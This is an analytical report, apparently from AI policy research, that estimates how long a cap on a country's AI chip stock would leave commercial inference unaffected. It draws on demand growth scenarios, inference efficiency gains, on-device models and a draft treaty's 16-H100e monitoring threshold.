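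The limit on supply also affects how much of a shortage an analyst should attribute to a cap. Suppose demand in Ruritania quadruples in a year, from the 600,000 chips that serve customers today to 2.4 million. If chip production could have increased that part of the stock only 2.6-fold, Ruritania would have had 1.56 million chips for customers without a cap. A freeze at 600,000 leaves a shortage of 1.8 million chips, but 840,000 of that would have happened anyway, so the cap accounts for the other 960,000.

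Official forecasts are much lower. The International Energy Agency projects that electricity use by the world's data centres will double by 2030, according to Scientific American. Most of those data centres do ordinary computing, so AI's electricity use could grow much faster than the total. If AI uses a fifth of the electricity now and takes all of the growth, its use would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 times today's total, a sixfold increase, or about 43 percent a year over five years. If the power needed per H100e also falls by a quarter each year, roughly the pace between the H100 and the GB200, AI computing would nearly double each year. The agency's projection is for the electricity data centres will use, which may be less than they would need to meet demand.

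### Low, middle and high growth

These figures support three rates of growth in inference demand at fixed efficiency.

| Scenario | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2× | 4× | The electricity forecast; unwanted servers and falling rents |
| Middle | 4× | 16× | Google's API traffic, up 4.6×; OpenAI's computing power, up about 4× a year |
| High | 10× | 100× | Tokens at all providers, up about 10× a year; Anthropic's revenue, up about 10× |

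The low scenario assumes that part of today's use is inflated and that companies soon stop paying for it. Demand would then grow more slowly than the stock of chips has grown lately, and the surplus of late 2026 would last.

The middle scenario is the best guess for 2027. Its growth rate is slightly below that of Google's API traffic over the past year because that traffic's growth has slowed a little. Alphabet reported a 40 percent rise in the latest quarter, which would compound to 3.8-fold over a year. Falling prices have inflated the API figure and usage limits elsewhere have held demand back, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

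The high scenario is right only if longer inputs cancel out the whole saving from running simple jobs on small models. Agents could lengthen inputs that much if other companies came to use them as OpenAI's researchers do. Anthropic's revenue shows that tenfold growth is possible for one company, but some of that growth probably came at the expense of competitors.

Extending the two faster scenarios to 2030 would be unwise. Demand that grows fourfold a year increases 256-fold in four years, and demand that grows tenfold a year increases 10,000-fold. Unless efficiency improved enormously, data centres would run out of electricity and customers out of money long before then.

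## How much more inference a fixed stock can serve

A country that cannot add chips can still serve more customers by getting more tokens out of each chip or by moving some of the work to smaller models. The possible gain depends on what limits a chip's speed during inference.

### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

A chip answers a request in two stages, the first of which, called prefill, processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on thousands of them together and use each parameter it fetches from memory thousands of times. The speed of prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During prefill, the chip also saves intermediate results it will reuse later.

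In the second stage, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Memory bandwidth limits this stage, since the chip has to fetch the parameters and the stored results again for each token.

Operators waste less of the chip's time by batching, which means serving many users together. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of every user's answer. It still has to fetch each user's stored results separately, so batching helps less as conversations get longer.

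Batching also makes each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives test results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 60 times as many in total, but each user got 32 per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. A provider that is short of chips can therefore serve more people by answering each more slowly, until the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

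### A worked example with 72 chips

Epoch AI turned this description into a formula and applied it to an Nvidia GB200 rack, in which 72 chips work together on one model. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. The model in the example is Kimi K2.6, whose 1 trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For a batch of B users, the work takes this long:

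| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Reading and writing memory (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | about 1 |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds are for the parameters. Reading 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the rack has to do it 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers. If the rack can calculate and read memory at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long the batch takes:

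batch time = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B)

output tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ batch time in seconds

With one user, the rack produces only about 1,150 tokens per second. With 869 users, both terms equal 1.3 milliseconds and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone down without raising the total. Epoch AI's more detailed version, in which some of the work cannot overlap, gives slightly over 600,000.

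Real chips fall short of their specifications. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same design, from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark InferenceX. The formula fit those runs best with the chips at 65 percent of their specified arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their specified memory bandwidth, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These corrections lower the rack's estimated output to about 400,000 tokens per second. This figure is still an extrapolation, because the uncorrected formula overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average and the runs with the highest output used systems much smaller than a full rack.

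By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks, which together had roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000, and 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

Long inputs take a lot of computation mainly because of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. An input 16 times as long takes 16 times as much arithmetic with the model's parameters but 256 times as much for attention.

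The highest figure is a ceiling, and providers probably serve far less. In spring 2026 the world's traffic was about 5 billion tokens per second, counting both input and output. If every request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, about 560 million of those would be output, less than 3 percent of what these racks could produce. Yet providers were already rationing. Many of the chips were doing research, the leading labs' models may need several times as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6, and providers need spare capacity for peak hours.

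The lowest figure, 500 million, is too low for agents. It assumes the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch for every request, but an agent's request mostly repeats text that the chips have already processed.

### What operators can gain without new chips

Epoch AI's formula already includes one of the main techniques, overlapping prefill with decode. While the rack waits for memory during one batch's decode, it does the arithmetic for the next batch's prompts. Serving 869 users would take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3 if the two stages ran one after the other, so in the formula the overlap raises output by up to two-thirds. Operators can get this gain only once, though they can still improve the scheduling. Nexithon Technologies reports that TaiChi, a research system from 2026, completed up to 40 percent more requests within set time limits than the best existing arrangements.

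Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic units. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed but multiplies total output by only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. The gains from speculative decoding and overlapping don't fully multiply, because both use the same idle units. Most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, so little of this one-off gain is left.

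Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the numbers take up half the memory, so each halving can at most double output. Few halvings are left. Kimi K2.6 already stores its parameters in 4 bits, and using far fewer would probably cause rounding errors large enough to make the answers unusable. Older chips gain less from going from 8 bits to 4. The H100, for example, has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it saves only memory.

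Prompt caching, which reuses stored results from earlier in a conversation, benefits agents most. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code on many kinds of chip. In their tests of one large model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Little of such an input is new. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, by the twentieth request of a session, the chip reuses stored results for about 235,000 tokens and processes only 1,600 new ones.

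WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight Nvidia chips running 512 coding sessions at once. Nexithon Technologies reports that 60 percent of the server's prefill work went to text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for earlier results raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. WEKA had an interest in the result, and a provider that already has such storage would gain nothing. But a cap on AI chips would not prevent anyone from buying more flash storage.

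Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese, uses 49 billion of about 1.6 trillion. Each therefore does roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. This comparison overstates the saving, because the model that uses them all would probably be more capable. The chips also still have to read nearly all the parameters when they serve a large batch, because different users' tokens need different ones. Most leading open models are already sparse, so another thirtyfold saving is very unlikely.

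Software tuning, unlike these techniques, has no obvious end point. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, describe new hardware as bringing a jump each year while software improves continuously. The published gains are large:

| Chip | Change in output from software alone | Period or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2× at some response speeds | October 2025 to February 2026 |
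| Nvidia B200 | 3× | against vLLM, a common open-source program |
| AMD MI355X | 19× | February to May 2026 |

The first result comes from TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026). The second is doubleAI's claim about its own product, in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026). The large labs may already have better software than vLLM. The AMD result, from Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), mostly shows how poor the software was in February.

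All three chips were fairly new, and engineers find the largest savings early in a chip's life and give older chips less attention. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, ran the very large model Kimi K3 poorly, partly because engineers had not concentrated on tuning the model for those chips. Older chips would get more attention under a cap, because their owners could no longer wait for new ones.

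### How much of the recent growth came from new chips

Li found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, an efficiency gain of about 1.8 times. Most or all of that gain probably came from better chips, so a country with a capped chip stock can't count on the same gain.

Li combined chip sales with an Inference Performance Index. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) describes the index as a comparison of hardware that includes memory and the links between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describe it as a measure of differences between chips. If the index holds software constant, as these descriptions suggest, the score of an unchanged set of chips would not have risen.

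The differences between chips are easily large enough to explain the 1.8. On the index, a GB300 provides about 25 times as much agentic inference as an H100, though it is only 2.5 times as fast at arithmetic. Nearly identical chips each provide 1.9 times as much inference in groups of 72 as they do in groups of eight, because faster links let more of them share one model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's own figures of 57.5 agents running at once on a GB300 and only 1.4 on an H200.

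A capped country could still get some of this by replacing old chips, if the cap counts H100e and allows replacement. Over Li's year, the world added 160 percent to its computing power and 360 percent to its inference capacity, so the new chips provided 2.25 times as much inference per H100e as the existing ones. If Ruritania replaced a fifth of its stock each year with chips that much better, its inference capacity would rise by 25 percent (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25) while its H100e stayed the same.

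Replacing the oldest chips first would help more. Ruritania could exchange a million H100s for 400,000 GB300s without exceeding its cap, and its agentic inference would rise tenfold on the index. It could do that only once, and a country that already has mostly recent chips would gain far less. Later generations might offer further gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's measurement that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as GB300, though a vendor's "up to" figure usually describes the most favourable case.

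### Why prices fall faster than throughput rises

Epoch's rack figures are for a model of fixed size. Customers mostly care about the price of an answer of a given quality, which has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

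A large part of this fall must come from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Owners of a fixed stock can benefit too, since they only have to load a different model. The gain can continue as long as developers keep finding better ways to train small models, though a cap would leave them fewer chips for that work.

But the price also falls for reasons that would not let a fixed stock serve more inference. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 a GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100 generation. Companies may also charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, which could explain why Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold after two years. A reader of their article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, in which case investor subsidies account for some of the fall.

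The slower rate is the better starting point for an established service, because competition has probably removed most of the early premium. If better chips account for a factor of 1.8, the 4.7 falls to about 2.6. Part of that still comes from cheaper hardware and thinner margins, and the rest from better software and smaller models. The same adjustment would reduce the average rate of 13 to about 7, but that figure includes more of the early premium.

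Providers would get the full gain only if their customers were content with current quality, and many are not. People who use AI for difficult work tend to move to the strongest model they can afford, and newer models can be much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6.

### The rebound effect

When efficiency lowers the price of a service, people use more of it, and this rebound can cancel some or all of the saving. Suppose better software halves the computing each request needs, and the price halves with it. If people then make 1.5 times as many requests, total computing falls by a quarter. If they make twice as many, it stays the same, and if they make three times as many, it rises by half.

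The evidence suggests a strong rebound but does not isolate it. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and that spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If Anthropic's prices for a given quality fell 13-fold a year and its spending on computing rose in line with its sales, use must have grown 52-fold a year. If the lower price caused all of that growth, each 1 percent cut raised use by about 1.5 percent, which is more than enough to cancel the saving. That estimate is surely too high, because many customers came for improved models or switched from a competitor, and much of the spending paid for research.

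People have also changed how they use AI as it became cheaper. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, lists larger models, longer reasoning and tasks with 20 to 100 turns as reasons total costs rise even though a given level of intelligence gets cheaper. Koparkar cites OpenRouter data showing that agentic work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. A customer who moves from chat to agents can therefore spend at least as much as before, even after a year's 13-fold fall in price, although they get more done.

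Under a binding cap, total computing cannot rise, so a rebound in demand makes queues longer or keeps prices from falling. Customers still get more answers than they would without the efficiency gain, but the gain removes less of the shortage than it would if demand stayed the same.

Adding all of this extra demand to the demand scenarios would count some of it twice, however. The middle scenario, fourfold growth a year, is based largely on Google's API traffic, which grew while prices were falling, so it already includes some of the demand created by lower prices. Dividing that growth by the efficiency gain gives a reasonable approximation of the growth in computing capacity needed, unless efficiency starts to improve much faster than it has recently.

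### A low and a high estimate

A reasonable low estimate is that an unchanged stock of chips can serve 1.5 times as much inference each year. This assumes that the large providers have already collected most of the one-off gains, and that better scheduling and tuning add a little more than TaiChi's 40 percent. It also assumes that customers keep moving to larger models, which cancels the savings from smaller ones.

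In the high estimate, the number of requests a fixed stock can serve triples each year. Software would have to double the chips' output each year, which is much slower than Nvidia's best recent result but fast for chips that engineers have already tuned. Half of the computing would also have to move to models that need a third as much, which would cut the total by a third and let the same chips serve 1.5 times as many requests.

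| Annual gain in inference from a fixed stock | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 1.5× | 2× |
| Smaller models for the same work | none | 1.5× |
| Total with the same chips | 1.5× | 3× |
| Total if owners also replace a fifth of the stock each year | 1.9× | 3.75× |

Over two years, the same chips could serve between 2.25 and 9 times as much inference. A ninefold gain over two years is much less likely than a threefold gain in one, because operators would have to find new savings after using up most of the one-off ones.

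## Moving inference to phones and personal computers

Providers that cannot add chips could also move some inference to users' phones and personal computers. These can run small models on processors that a cap on data-centre chips would probably not cover.

### What limits a model on a personal device

The device's owner downloads the model's parameters once. The device then runs the same two stages as a data centre, prefill and decode, but for one person and without an internet connection.

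A device's memory limits which models it can run. At 4 bits each, 9 billion parameters take up 4.5 gigabytes, and the results stored during a conversation need additional memory. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) measured a peak of 6.9 gigabytes for two models of this size on an iPhone 17 Pro. The phone has 12 gigabytes in total, which leaves little for other apps. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* includes only models that fit in 8 gigabytes.

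Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode, as it does in a data centre. For a single user:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, give the bandwidth of an iPhone 16 Pro and of the M4 Max, a chip in Apple's high-end laptops and desktops. For models stored at 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives these limits:

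| Device | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Model | Read per token | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 | LFM2.5-2.6B | 1.3 GB | 46 tokens per second |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 | Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 34 tokens per second |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 | GPT-OSS-120B | about 2.5 GB | about 220 tokens per second |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is much larger than Qwen3-32B but faster, because it is sparse, using only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. It still needs about 60 gigabytes of memory to hold the rest.

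Real speeds are lower. At 46 tokens per second, LFM2.5-2.6B would generate a 256-token answer in 5.6 seconds. Artificial Analysis measured 8.0 seconds on the newer iPhone 17 Pro, including the time to process a 1,024-token prompt. The slightly larger Nanbeige4.2-3B generated only 14 tokens per second.

Battery and heat matter most for long jobs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that an iPhone 16 Pro drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question with a 4-billion-parameter model. That is about 350 joules, or 0.7 percent of a battery of around 14 watt-hours. The battery could easily handle a few dozen questions a day, but an agent running continuously would empty it in an hour and a half. The phone has no fan, so it would probably slow down from the heat before then.

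A personal device also has only one user, so it can't gain efficiency by batching queries from many people. In a test on Nvidia's B200, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters used 6,449 joules per query when the chip handled one query at a time, and 548 joules when it handled 64. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, so it was completing about 40 times as many queries per second. The same chip in someone's home would do a small fraction of the work it does in a data centre. Running models on personal devices therefore uses chips inefficiently, but people have already bought those chips for other reasons, and they are idle most of the day.

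### What local models could do in 2026

The best phone models are good at short, self-contained problems but do poorly on factual questions. In Artificial Analysis' tests from August 2026, Nanbeige4.2-3B solved 96 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the best score of any model on the phone in a test of factual knowledge was 15 percent. The models also need time to reason. Nanbeige4.2-3B tied for first place with an average score of 63, but its score fell to 18 when it had to finish each answer within a minute. Artificial Analysis left out tests of long tasks with many steps because small models score close to zero on them.

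Device makers have started to build such models into their operating systems. Apple announced a model that has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. It uses the model for Siri's voices and for dictation. Simon (2026) measured the model on a Mac in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*. The Mac keeps most of the model in flash storage and loads only the parts a prompt needs, so the model and its safety filters used 2.0 gibibytes of memory, compared with about 15 for a similar open model. Apple recommends it to app developers for tasks such as summarising and classifying text, but advises against using it for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. It came last of four models in Simon's mathematics test.

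Expensive laptops can do far more. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on Artificial Analysis' general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. In November, Edge0 (2026) released a model with 145 billion parameters that it says runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens per second with 29 gigabytes of memory. That is 1.6 bits per parameter, so the company has either compressed the model very heavily or keeps part of it in storage. Edge0 also says the model rivals leading cloud models at coding, but these are the company's claims about its own product.

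### How far devices are behind the frontier

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card costing less than $2,500, could on its own run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

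Those data end in August 2025, but the lag has probably not grown much since. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open models of any size were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Ahmad Osman, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026.

Models that run on phones are further behind. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67 percent on GPQA Diamond in August 2026, a level that the leading models in Epoch AI's table passed in December 2024. Qwen3.5 9B scored 79 percent, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. The lag on this test is about 18 to 20 months, or slightly less if the phone models came out some time before they were tested. The lag in factual knowledge would be much longer.

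### Which requests could move

In the largest study of this question, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and a smaller number of exam questions to more than 20 models small enough to run locally. The reasoning and exam questions had known answers. For the chat prompts, they used another model to judge whether the local answer was at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

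The best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B on an M4 Max, succeeded on 71.3 percent of queries, up from 23.2 percent for the best local model in 2023. The study's headline figure is 88.7 percent, but it counts a query as a success if any of the local models got it right. A real device would have to store all those models and choose the right one before answering each query. Even 71.3 percent requires a computer with far more memory than most people's computers have. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a model with 4 billion parameters got 38 percent right.

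The authors also simulated a day of 80.2 million queries in which software sent each one either to a local model or to a data centre. When the software always chose correctly, four small models handled 80.7 percent of the queries. If it recognised only 80 percent of those and sent the rest to the data centre, about 65 percent of all queries would stay on devices.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single questions, so dictation, translation, short summaries and simple questions are good candidates for moving, while long-running agents mostly are not. Coding agents' requests average more than 16,000 tokens, the limit Artificial Analysis sets for its main phone tests because a 64,000-token window doesn't fit in a phone's memory. A powerful laptop can run agents, but slowly. In a small test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of 80 programming and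 system tasks on an M4 Max and 39.7 percent on a server with eight H100s, but the M4 Max took 11 times as long.

### Where the cap stops

Whether moving inference to phones and personal computers relieves a cap depends on which processors the cap counts. An iPhone 16 Pro's AI processor does 35 trillion operations per second, or about 0.018 H100e. A billion of these phones would add up to 18 million H100e, nearly as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If a treaty counted every processor, phones that are idle most of the day would use up most of a country's allowance, so any workable cap needs to exempt processors below some performance threshold.

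The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires groups of chips above 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) to be in monitored facilities, while smaller groups can stay where they are. The draft doesn't cap national stocks, but a stock cap could use the same threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. About 40 RTX 5090 cards, costing $100,000 in total, or 900 iPhones would have the same arithmetic speed. Personal devices and a server for a small office are far below the threshold.

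That exemption reduces the cost of a cap. Even under a very low cap, people would keep dictation, translation and simple chatbots, and each request they run on their own devices would leave more capacity in data centres for work that can only be done there. Companies could also buy small servers for their staff, which would relieve the shortage more efficiently than phones because a server can batch requests from a whole office.

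But the exemption also weakens the cap. A country could in principle divide a million H100s into 62,500 groups of 16 and have nothing to declare, though the draft tracks new chips from the factory, which would make this hard to hide. The cap would also weaken gradually as small models improve, and nobody could take back the ones people had already downloaded. If a cap froze the best data-centre models at their present level while research on small models continued, models that run on gaming computers might catch up in about a year, and those that run on phones in less than two.

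The computation needed for training is falling too. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls threefold each year for a model of a given ability, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. At that rate, in a little over three years a single RTX 5090 could do the work that takes 16 H100s today. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting research on better algorithms instead, but that has serious drawbacks too.

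Monitoring home computers raises a strong privacy objection. Software that checked what they were running would see people's private letters and medical questions, whereas inspectors in a data centre see a company's servers. Governments could instead limit the speed or memory of new devices, but that would also hurt people who play games or edit video. It seems better to accept that a stock cap won't cover inference on personal devices. Phones and gaming computers have slow connections to each other, which makes them a poor replacement for a training cluster, so a cap can still restrict the largest training runs while people use small models freely.

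Memory prices affect how quickly inference moves to phones and personal computers. Memory was expensive in 2026, in large part because AI data centres were buying so much of it, which discouraged manufacturers from putting more into ordinary phones. Apple's use of flash storage is one way around the problem. A binding cap would also help, because the companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones and could shift production. Personal devices would then become more capable just as cloud services became scarcer.

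### A low and a high share

No published figures show how inference computing divides between short requests and agents, so any estimate of how much could move to phones and personal computers is rough. The coding agent in the earlier example processed about 21 times as much new text as an average request. If computing rises in proportion to new text and agents do one in five tasks, short requests use 16 percent of the computing. If agents do one in twenty, short requests use 48 percent.

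The low estimate assumes that devices can handle 38 percent of short requests, the iPhone 16 Pro's result, and that a quarter of those requests come from people who have a suitable device and use it. The high estimate uses the 80 percent figure from the simulation with perfect choices, assuming that better models have since made up for imperfect choices. It also assumes that a cap makes cloud services expensive enough for people to use their own devices for three-quarters of the requests those devices can handle.

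| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inference computing used by short requests | 16% | 48% |
| Share of those requests that devices can handle | 38% | 80% |
| Share of those that people actually run on devices | 25% | 75% |
| **Share of inference demand that devices absorb** | **about 2%** | **about 30%** |

The true share is probably nearer the low end. Providers already use small models for many easy requests, so moving these requests to devices saves less computing than moving the same number of average requests. The estimate also leaves out recommender systems, which depend on data from millions of users and have to stay in data centres. Even moving 30 percent would not relieve a cap for long. If demand grows fourfold a year, as in the middle scenario, new demand would use up the freed capacity in about three months.

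## How high a cap must be to leave commercial use alone

A cap does not affect commercial use as long as the chips it allows can meet all customer demand at today's prices. An analyst can use three numbers to estimate how long that will last. Headroom, H, is the computing capacity the cap makes available for inference, divided by the capacity inference uses today. Demand growth, g, is the factor by which demand at fixed efficiency grows each year. The efficiency gain, e, is the factor by which the amount of inference the same stock can serve grows each year.

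The number of chips customers need is therefore multiplied by g ÷ e every year, and the cap binds once that growth has used up the headroom:

years until the cap binds = ln(H) ÷ ln(g ÷ e)

ln is the natural logarithm, and the division gives the number of multiplications by g ÷ e needed to reach H. Suppose H is 3, demand quadruples each year and efficiency rises 1.8-fold a year. The number of chips needed then grows about 2.2-fold a year, reaching 2.2 times today's number after one year and 4.9 times after two. The cap binds when it passes three times today's number, after about 1.4 years. If demand instead grows tenfold a year, the cap binds after about 0.6 years.

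The formula applies only if g is larger than e. If efficiency grows at least as fast as demand, customers never need more chips than they use now, so even a freeze would not restrict them.

To last n years, a cap must start at (g ÷ e)ⁿ times present inference use. If demand grows fourfold a year, a cap meant to last five years must start at about 54 times present use. Doubling a fixed cap makes it last only about ten months longer.

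If phones and personal computers absorb a share d of demand, data centres have to serve only the rest, and the headroom rises from H to H ÷ (1 − d). At the high estimate of 30 percent, a headroom of 3 becomes 4.3, and the cap binds after 1.8 years instead of 1.4. At the low estimate of 2 percent, the cap binds nine days later than it would without these devices.

### How much headroom a freeze leaves

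If every research chip could move to inference, the headroom H under a freeze would be one divided by the share of the stock that already serves customers. Given the earlier bounds on that share, H would be between 1.2 and 5.

More recent figures point to the lower half of that range. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reports a claim by Positron AI that inference is two-thirds of AI workloads, which would make H 1.5. Positron sells inference servers, so it has an interest in reporting a high share. O'Reilly's *This week in AI the web belongs to agents now* includes a forecast that organisations will spend about $23 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in AI-optimised clouds this year, which would make H about 1.8. That forecast must define the market narrowly, since OpenAI alone planned to spend more than the $42 billion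 total. The even split Epoch AI found at OpenAI in 2025 would make H 2.

A freeze therefore probably leaves headroom of at most 1.5 to 2. Headroom of 3 would require a cap of 1.5 to 2 times today's stock.

Some of this headroom may be unusable. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* cites an old rule that business computers should run at 80 percent of capacity, with the rest left for spikes in demand. If an analyst measures today's inference by the work chips do, without counting the idle chips that providers keep for busy hours, a headroom of 2 is effectively 1.6. At fourfold growth, it would last seven months instead of ten.

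### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time, using the ranges from the earlier estimates. The starting point is H = 3, g = 4 and e = 1.8 with no help from devices, which gives 1.4 years.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Years until the cap binds | Favourable value | Years until the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth (g) | 10× | 0.6 | 2× | 10.4 |
| Efficiency gain (e) | 1.5× | 1.1 | 3× | 3.8 |
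| Headroom (H) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Share absorbed by devices | 2% | 1.4 | 30% | 1.8 |

Demand growth affects the answer most, followed by efficiency. Better data on how today's chips are split between research and inference would change the answer by less than two years.

When g and e are close, small changes in either greatly alter how long the headroom lasts. If owners also replaced a fifth of their chips each year and efficiency reached the high estimate of 3.75, a headroom of 3 would last 17 years at fourfold growth and would never run out at twofold growth.

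Published evidence on efficiency is too imprecise to rule out either a quick shortage or a very slow one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices to estimate that AI prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. If efficiency explained all of that fall, e would be about 2.1. But when Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the yearly rate changed by a factor of about 1.6. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, tried to isolate how much of the price fall came from better algorithms, and their results became much noisier when they added more tests.

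Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens per task. Those extra tokens are already included in g if an analyst measures demand in tokens, but an analyst who measures it in finished tasks should use an e much closer to 1.

The five-year figure of 54 is also fragile because it assumes that demand quadruples every year. If growth slowed to twofold after two years, a cap about 7 times present use would be enough. The analyst itsericding expects an even sharper slowdown in *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, a forecast that centres on Chinese AI, with growth of 9.4-fold in 2025–2026 and then only 1.8-fold a year until 2030. Efficiency gains of 1.8-fold a year would cancel the later growth.

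Chip production also limits supply. In May, Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, and Li later measured 4.6-fold growth for agentic work. If demand grew fourfold a year, supply would roughly keep pace without a cap, so a cap would cause nearly all of any shortage. If demand grew tenfold, there would be a shortage even without a cap.

### Research and inference under one ceiling

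The calculation so far assumes that labs move chips from research to inference whenever customers need them. If labs kept all their research chips for research, a freeze would leave inference with a headroom of exactly 1 and would constrain it from the first day.

Companies have a good commercial reason to cut research first. If Anthropic spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for customers, as in the earlier example, each dollar of that computing brings in $2.50 now, while research computing brings in nothing until later. As scarcity raises prices, using chips for research means giving up more revenue. Moving the chips is also quick. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, Anthropic expected to be able to use more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 within a month.

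But the labs faced the same choice before any cap existed, and they kept a great deal of computing for research. In 2026 OpenAI limited subscribers' use of Codex even as its own researchers' use of coding agents rose sharply. No lab wants to be the first to stop research, because its rivals would soon have better models to sell.

Customers also differ a lot in what they pay. A free user may earn a provider less per chip than either research or a paying programmer. If chips ran short, providers would most likely cut back first on free users and cheap subscriptions, then on the more speculative experiments, and last on well-paid professional use and the training of flagship models. Epoch AI expects a similar pattern in any shortage, with everyday users moving to small models and the largest models being used for work such as coding.

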